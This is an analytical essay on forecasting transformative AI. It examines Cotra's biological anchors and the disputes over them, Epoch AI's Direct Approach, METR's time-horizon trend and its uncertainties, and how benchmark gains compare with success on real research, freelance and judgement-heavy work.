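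It can't show that her threshold is right, because nobody has yet observed transformative AI, so nobody knows how much computation it takes. Agreement between the corrected model and current opinion is also a weak test, since many people hold that opinion because of the same trends.

Cotra also gave too little probability to dates that now look likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that she had used single values for the price and algorithm trends where she should have used ranges. Her 8% probability for 2030 therefore reflected uncertainty about the threshold but almost none about how quickly it would be reached.

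As long as present growth rates last, uncertainty about the threshold matters less than it used to, because each order of magnitude takes about a year. *Takeoff speeds update* says physical compute can grow at its current pace until about 2030, after which the next generation of systems would require hundreds of billions of dollars for each leading company. AI might reach a threshold near 10³⁴ before spending slows, but one near 10⁴¹ could take a very long time to reach. The only thing in the record of the past six years that favours the lower figure is the general impression that current systems are already close.

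### Disputes about the method

In a 2021 essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with biology altogether. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know enough about food and electricity to see that the comparison is meaningless. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and Yudkowsky argued that comparing two unknowns cannot produce an estimate.

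He also objected to treating new ideas as a multiplier on computing power. If algorithms had only become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, researchers with 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing power could reproduce the AI of 2021, which they plainly could not. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to be built with methods that Cotra's model could not represent, and sooner than she predicted.

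Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, answered with evidence from chess. A team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern software, or less than a thousandth with modern hardware, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But Christiano added that software matters more if the goal is to reach the standard of chess played in 2015, because the old programs could not use enough extra computation to play that well. Mark Xu, another researcher, said that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range.

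Together, these replies defend Cotra only in part. A multiplier works well for estimating how much less compute today's methods need to repeat an old result. But no method has yet achieved transformative AI, so the multiplier may have no fixed value for it. The same difficulty probably explains some of her error about algorithms, since she took her rate from a task that AI had already mastered.

By 2026 Alexander thought that no paradigm change had occurred. He noticed one break in the trends, around 2024, when developers began giving systems more computation at the time of use, but he judged it too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. Critics of his retrospective reply that this is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it produced better systems without the usual growth in training. Both readings are defensible. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late,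 but most of the progress since then has come from scaling up the methods she was extrapolating.

Alexander's argument about the horizon anchors is weaker. He treats the seconds-long version as ruled out because METR, an evaluation organisation, has measured that AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a system needs during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. If systems trained largely on predicting the next word can do hours of work, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

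The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the whole model was essentially Moore's law, the historical trend of computing getting cheaper. If that trend continues for long enough, computation will eventually pass any threshold, even one based on simulating all of evolution. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given this one. He concedes the more general point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, for which nostalgebraist had given the algorithmic forecast as an example.

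The date from Cotra's model depends strongly on the assumed trends in computing prices and spending. From June to October 2022, 80 people with strong forecasting records and 89 subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's assumptions. The tournament's median answers imply that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every 8.4 years, compared with her two. With the tournament's inputs, her model's median moves from around 2050 to around 2090, although the biological anchors stay the same.

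The tournament's forecasts have proved inaccurate. They imply that the largest runs grow about 1.3-fold a year in physical computation, but the actual rate has been about fourfold. The median forecast for the most expensive run of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, which is closer in proportion to Cotra's $1 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* also finds the tournament's price forecasts for 2024 and 2030 so far off that its later ones deserve little weight. This evidence favours Cotra's inputs, but changing a few trend lines moves the date by 40 years, which shows that the biology does little to constrain it.

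### A threshold without biology

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to replace the anchors with something more measurable. Their Direct Approach, from 2023, starts with scaling laws for language models. As training compute grows, a model's errors in predicting human text fall towards a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The remaining gap determines how much writing an ideal judge would have to read to tell the model from a person. If the gap is d per token (a word or piece of a word, with d in natural logarithmic units), reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes about

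ln(10) / d tokens

For a gap of 0.01 this is 230 tokens, a long paragraph. For 0.0001 it is 23,000, enough for a substantial research paper.

If even an ideal judge could not distinguish a system's papers from those of scientists, the system could presumably do the thinking that goes into such papers. The computation needed to reach that point is an upper bound on what the work requires, because a less perfect imitator might also be able to do it. Barnett used this kind of reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

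This range overlaps with Cotra's middle anchors, and it comes from measurements of AI systems instead of guesses about synapses. It still depends on scaling laws holding far beyond the data used to fit them. A scientific paper also leaves out much of what scientists do, such as running experiments and abandoning the ones that fail.

Ege Erdil, whose growth model with Besiroglu appeared earlier, has argued more generally that reasoning from first principles can be better than extrapolation for tasks AI cannot yet do. When every system scores zero on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend, even if the first success is close. They can at least get an answer by estimating the computation required. But that answer is unreliable if they leave out something important, as Moravec did when he reasoned from first principles and omitted the computation needed for training.

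### From an affordable system to a changed society

Cotra used the year in which someone could pay for a sufficiently large training run as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She acknowledged that it might arrive later, if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments, or earlier, if several specialised systems transformed the economy before any single one could. She judged that the reasons for delay and for earlier arrival roughly cancelled out for the median, which she rounded from 2052 to 2050.

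Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on society, calling a model transformative only if its release would speed up growth about tenfold. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she supports the link between this definition and the anchors with a thought experiment about a virtual worker who can do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person. She believes such a worker would be enough for growth on that scale, but the FLOP calculation does not test this belief. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. If so, the model could give the same year for tenfold growth as for some milder change.

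Davidson's model includes more economics but has a similar gap. It counts a task as automatable if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and it leaves out any delay between being able to automate a task and doing so.

The definition also affects what would count as a failed prediction. Suppose a company trains a system in 2031 with the equivalent of 3×10³⁴ FLOP, and the world economy keeps growing at 3%. A defender of the model could say that the system was not transformative and that the true threshold must be one of the higher anchors. The alternative explanation is that the system could do the work but society did not change much, which would never show up as an error in the estimate of computation.

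## METR's time horizon: a date from the length of tasks

Cotra's forecast depended on an estimate of how much computation transformative AI would take, which nobody could get by testing existing systems. METR, a non-profit, tests existing systems to measure their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In 2025 METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters can extend that trend to estimate when horizons will reach a week or a month of human work.

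According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors and AI researchers pore over the resulting chart, and AI companies compete for the highest score. METR was more reserved when it announced the result in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describing capabilities as growing very rapidly "in some sense" but calling the connection to real-world impact unclear.

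### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One example is picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, for example, takes about nine minutes. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task.

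METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary mean does. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. AI systems with tools for running programs then tried each task about eight times.

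Systems succeed less often on longer tasks. For each system, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, σ is the logistic function, β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p equals one half.

If a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1, then t/h is ¼ for a 30-minute task, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%. For an eight-hour task, the chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both doubled at almost the same pace.

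Some work is only worth automating if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the curve in this example, that would limit the system to tasks of about two and a half minutes, but the curve is not reliable so far from the middle. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

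A system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon isn't how long a system can work unattended. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

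### Doubling times and error bars

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Extending the line put a one-month horizon, which they defined as 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

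In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the test, with more tasks and twice as many long ones. It compared the two versions as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR gives them:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
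| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The shorter doubling times in the right-hand column come mostly from the change of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest systems instead of retesting them.

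The estimates for single systems are much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, no better than that of older systems. This may be partly because METR fits one slope to the whole curve. A system that starts solving more of the very long tasks therefore gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon.

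In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for this estimate as 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

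These uncertainties can shift the forecast date by a year or more. A 12-hour horizon must double 3.8 times to reach one month. Starting in February 2026, that would take until early 2028 at 196 days per doubling, mid-2027 at 131 days, and January 2027 at 89 days. The starting horizon matters about as much. At 131 days per doubling, starting from 5 hours gives November 2027, and starting from 66 hours gives July 2026.

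METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on a suite that now includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also reports that systems were weaker on work that required judgement.

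The seven-month trend's forecasts of time horizons have so far been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes forecasting a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. The leading system's horizon was about five hours when the forecast was made, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved much of that increase early in 2026.

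### "Over 1000 times as capable"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* concludes from the trend that within six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable as they are today". A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, or more than 1,000-fold in six years. At that rate, systems would complete tasks that take people over 1,000 times as long as the tasks they complete today. The paper's conclusion about capability also requires assuming that a system with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

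Lewis (2026) shows in *General capability* that, under this assumption, the single version upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes by a later estimate, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis thinks hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially largely because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables takes many times longer over them than an adult does. An adult without the training might need weeks for a question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers in an hour, but few would say that the student is hundreds of times as capable. If human times behave like this, steady gains in ability produce exponential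 growth in horizons. METR's data fit the idea, because each additional six percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. When the same results are charted as the percentage of tasks solved, the exponential becomes straight lines.

Task lengths also depend on who is doing the work. When METR timed repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes might take a contractor two hours. An AI system that could just manage that repair would have a time horizon of ten minutes or two hours, depending on whom METR had timed.

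The paper cautions that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but the problem of scale would remain even if the test covered every task in the economy.

One could defend the exponential reading as a claim about economic value, since employers pay for time and a system that saves a month of work is worth far more to them than one that saves an hour. Lewis allows that this is partly a matter of interpretation, but the evidence for such a claim would have to come from wages and output.

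The choice of scale does not change the date at which horizons reach a month. If the line crosses 167 hours in 2028, it does so whether a month-long horizon means a thousandfold gain in capability or a modest one. The scale matters when someone uses the steepness of the curve to infer how much society will change.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

The scale can also create or hide sudden jumps, a point researchers disputed in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that large models could do some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models had scored almost zero, and called these abilities emergent. The finding worried forecasters because an ability that appears without warning cannot be predicted from a trend.

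Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model's chance of getting each of five digits right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting all five right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who looks only at complete answers sees little progress and then a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, performance mostly improved smoothly.

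Wei answered that for many tasks people want the complete answer. A sum with one wrong digit is no use to an accountant, so the jump is real for the accountant, but a forecaster who had tracked accuracy on individual digits could have predicted it.

A long software task resembles the five-digit sum because a system has to get many steps right in a row. Lewis uses this to question whether progress really sped up in 2024. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the acceleration appears at about the point where systems had finished the short set and were working through the longer one. If small improvements in single steps produce large improvements on long tasks, steady progress would look faster once systems reached the long tasks. Combining the two sets also means that better results can lower the estimated horizon. When Lewis changed the data so that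 Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%, because the better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three measures, but Lewis replies that the others may share the problem, since test makers introduced many new reasoning tests at about the time that developers introduced systems trained to reason. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train systems by trial and reward. So the acceleration might be real but limited to such work.

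Lewis's argument is plausible but far from proven. Even if it is right, it gives little reason to expect slower growth in measured horizons, because future systems will also work on long tasks. It mainly undermines the claim that something about AI itself changed in 2024.

### Computing power and the horizon

Extending the trend by the calendar assumes that whatever has driven it will continue. Growth in computing power is the obvious candidate, but there is hardly enough public data to check. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the records of 62 systems up to August 2026. Forty-three had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none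 had a time horizon. A curve relating compute to time horizon would therefore rest on seven closed systems, all from before 2026.

Costa also compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test, again using seven systems. If the new version changed every horizon by the same factor, a plot of new against old estimates on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so no single factor can convert one series to the other. At that slope, if one system's horizon was 32 times as long as another's on the old test, it would be about 64 times as long on the new one.

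The result comes from only seven systems, and the interval only just excludes 1, but it agrees with METR's own finding that growth looked faster on the new tasks. Costa also found that 73% of the substantive measurements in the audit came from METR's programme. These measurements are useful, but any error in METR's tasks or methods affects all of them, and no comparable programme exists that could reveal it.

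Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, filled the gap with a model. In it, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers spend more computation on experiments. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%, and let r be the percentage by which algorithms improve, in the long run, when experimental compute grows by 1%. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

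growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

The first term in the bracket is the direct effect of more training, and r is the indirect effect through better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for r in one calculation, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. With that multiplier, the horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows fourfold a year. If compute only doubles each year, half the growth rate in logarithmic terms, the horizon doubles every 13 to 14 months.

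They applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because 80% horizons are shorter and more of their growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The model assumes away an important possibility, that AI systems will speed up AI research enough to keep progress going without more computation. Whitfill and colleagues provide a modest test of its other main assumption, that γ stays constant, using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, horizons rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, but levelled off somewhat at the top. For Qwen, they had to infer the horizons from other benchmarks.

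The model's 2029 date assumes the slower, seven-month doubling time. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days or faster, as they have in newer data, they will reach a month at 50% reliability before the projected slowdown begins, and the slowdown will delay only more demanding milestones. But if horizons have accelerated since 2024 without a matching acceleration in compute, the two are not proportional, and the model is incomplete.

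### Marcus, Witkin and METR's own list of limitations

In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that human time, the vertical axis of METR's graph, is a poor measure of what AI can do, because tasks that take people equally long can differ enormously in how hard they are for a machine. They also considered the 50% success rate arbitrary.

Within METR's suite, human time predicts success better than this suggests. Kwa and colleagues found that it explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. The choice of a 50% success rate also makes little difference to the trend, since 80% horizons double about as quickly. But Marcus and Davis have a good case if people take the chart to describe AI in general. The January note for METR estimates that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100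 times shorter than those for software. It also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even within software, OpenAI found a puzzling exception. In its benchmark of paid freelance jobs, the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether models could do it.

The writer Nathan Witkin argued that METR drew its human times from too few people, who were not representative. METR concedes much of this, writing in its note that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. On all but the shortest tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its averages because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting the failures would have made the tasks look longer.

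METR's main reply is that such errors affect the level of the line much more than its slope. If every task length were ten times too high, correcting the lengths would delay the forecast date by 3.3 doublings, which is about two years at the original rate or 14 months at the faster one. This is a good answer if the error is about the same for short and long tasks, but an error that grew with length would also change the slope. According to the note, that effect would probably be small, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. The note also reports a worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no human completion times.

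Construct validity is a more serious problem, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular workplace, and have results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves. This is the best evidence that the trend is more than a product of tidy tests. The evidence is limited because a program could score even the messiest of these tasks, and the note for METR points out that developers can train their systems on any task a program can score. Performance can be much lower outside METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents succeeded at 46% of in-house research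 tasks of two to four hours, eight months after a public system had reached a 12-hour horizon on METR's test.

The note also warns against treating a longer horizon as a proportional gain in automation. A system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. To work out how much time a system saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend instructing it, waiting for it and checking its output.

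Despite all this, the author stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030, though METR's later figures suggest that 2030 is too late. It is less clear what a system with that horizon could do. Most projects that take people a month involve working with others, but every task in the original suite is self-contained. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year job alone, or it might need as much guidance from a manager as a human employee gets. The note's author thinks there is currently no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involved a continuing exchange with a person.

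## Checking benchmark gains against real work

METR wrote or collected its tasks to serve as tests. Since late 2025, several organisations have published results on work that somebody wanted done anyway, such as fixing a company's experiments or completing a freelance project. AI systems have improved quickly at much of this work too, but they succeed less often than their time horizons might suggest. How much of the difference comes from the systems and how much from the measurements is disputed.

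### OpenAI's records of its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps, succeeded at tasks its research staff gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, not by measured times, and an AI system called an "agentic classifier" judged whether each task had succeeded. The results leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 of every 100 tasks were left out, a reported success rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from 35% to 65%.

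Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the agents had a lot of help. In the last six months of the data, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In a second report in November, OpenAI used a revised method to estimate how often agents complete tasks on their own. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

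In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. Both can be true if the system gets frequent help or completes the longest tasks only some of the time.

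Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

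With a spread this wide, the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose their success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of their work to half, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI itself warned that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

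The success rates could instead understate the improvement if the tasks within each length group became harder over time. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks. The records also cover only the tasks that researchers thought worth delegating, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. A 46% success rate therefore doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of a researcher's job.

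### Naam's factor of 30

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates the length of the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. For OpenAI he gets about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Similar data from Google DeepMind, released with its Gemini Argon model, give about nine minutes. Naam puts the benchmark-based estimates 33 times higher for OpenAI, at roughly nine hours, and 41 times higher for Google, at roughly six hours.

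Naam's comparison figures of nine and six hours come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI system a general score, and not from METR's measurements. Among the systems METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, so a newer system's horizon can be estimated from its score. An error of five points would change Naam's ratio by a factor of two. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that figure instead would make the gaps 15-fold and 27-fold, though the agents that OpenAI used in October were newer and probably better.

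A larger part of the gap probably comes from how the human times were obtained. METR says a two-hour task in its suite is one that would take a new hire or freelancer with little background two hours, and that an expert who already knows the project would probably need less time. In METR's test on its own software, described in the previous section, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, the same correction would shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam replies that people expected this problem to produce a gap of up to tenfold, well short of what he finds. But a tenfold correction would leave a factor of only about three for other causes to explain.

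Several differences could plausibly explain the rest. The two sets of tasks differ in content, and METR's are tidier. METR found that performance drops substantially when people, instead of a program, judge the work as a whole. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out other differences that METR acknowledges. None of METR's tasks involves working or competing with other agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

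Naam is therefore right that an 80% horizon of nine hours doesn't mean a company can hand over a day's work and usually get it back finished. But this doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks by a factor of 30, because the two numbers are based on different people's hours on different work.

### Is the gap growing?

If the gap stays the same, it only delays the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by 1.8 years at METR's doubling time since 2023 (131 days), or by 2.7 years at the long-run rate (196 days). Naam accepts this and notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

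The published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to fit it. The table uses the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, which is 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
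| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October figure for the 80% horizon happens to match Naam's, although he adjusted the success rates and this calculation does not. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's long-run rate and its faster recent one. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. If both trends continued, agents would complete one-month tasks half the time by about mid-2029, but would not reach 80% reliability on them until about 2041.

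So the gap widens at 80% reliability but hardly at all at 50%. Part of the reason, as mentioned earlier, is that agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened METR's curve and held down the 80% horizon. If agents had completed only 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16. The 80% horizon is therefore a poor basis for concluding that progress is slow, since it can more than double when performance is worse. The 16-minute figure is also an extrapolation, because the success rates cover much longer tasks, of two to eight hours.

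Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives another reason to distrust horizons of this length. He reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If OpenAI's tasks behave similarly, 80% horizons of 9, 16 and 25 minutes could reflect almost the same ability.

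There is still a real problem behind Naam's figure. Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or a broken tool. If 15% of tasks were impossible for these reasons, agents would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to correct for this and says his conclusions barely change. If he is right, agents are unreliable even on quite short jobs, and a longer 50% horizon won't necessarily fix that. The Google data cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing.

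### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's, so agents get no credit for work that is nearly good enough. The index also compares agents with work that somebody paid for, unlike a benchmark designed so that a program can score it.

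The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

That is a 16-fold increase in little more than a year, but such ratios exaggerate growth when percentages are near zero and hide it when they are near 100. METR's curve allows a rough comparison with time horizons, because when its slope, β, is 1, the odds of success on a task are proportional to the horizon. The odds here rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, or 27-fold, which is what a horizon that doubled every 80 days would produce. METR's fastest estimate of the doubling time, for systems since 2024, is 89 days. The calculation depends on the slope and compares the best agent on only two dates, so the close agreement shouldn't be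 taken too seriously. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark progress has stopped carrying over to paid work.

The index is still a benchmark, and companies now announce their scores on it. Freelance projects also suit AI better than many jobs do. A freelancer delivers a product that someone can compare with another, and the client has already decided what to ask for, whereas an employee often has to work out what to produce.

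### Work that needs judgement

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its researchers graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

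Epoch AI's result looks much worse than 41.3%, but the two tests used different standards. Work could be as good as a freelancer's and still fall short of what a research organisation wants to publish under its name. One employer's tasks are also a small sample. The comparison between the two models is more informative, because they score roughly the same on Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results but differ by 17 points on real work. This is direct evidence that the index has limited construct validity, since it doesn't capture something that matters to an employer.

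METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes in its summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article links this weakness to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research.

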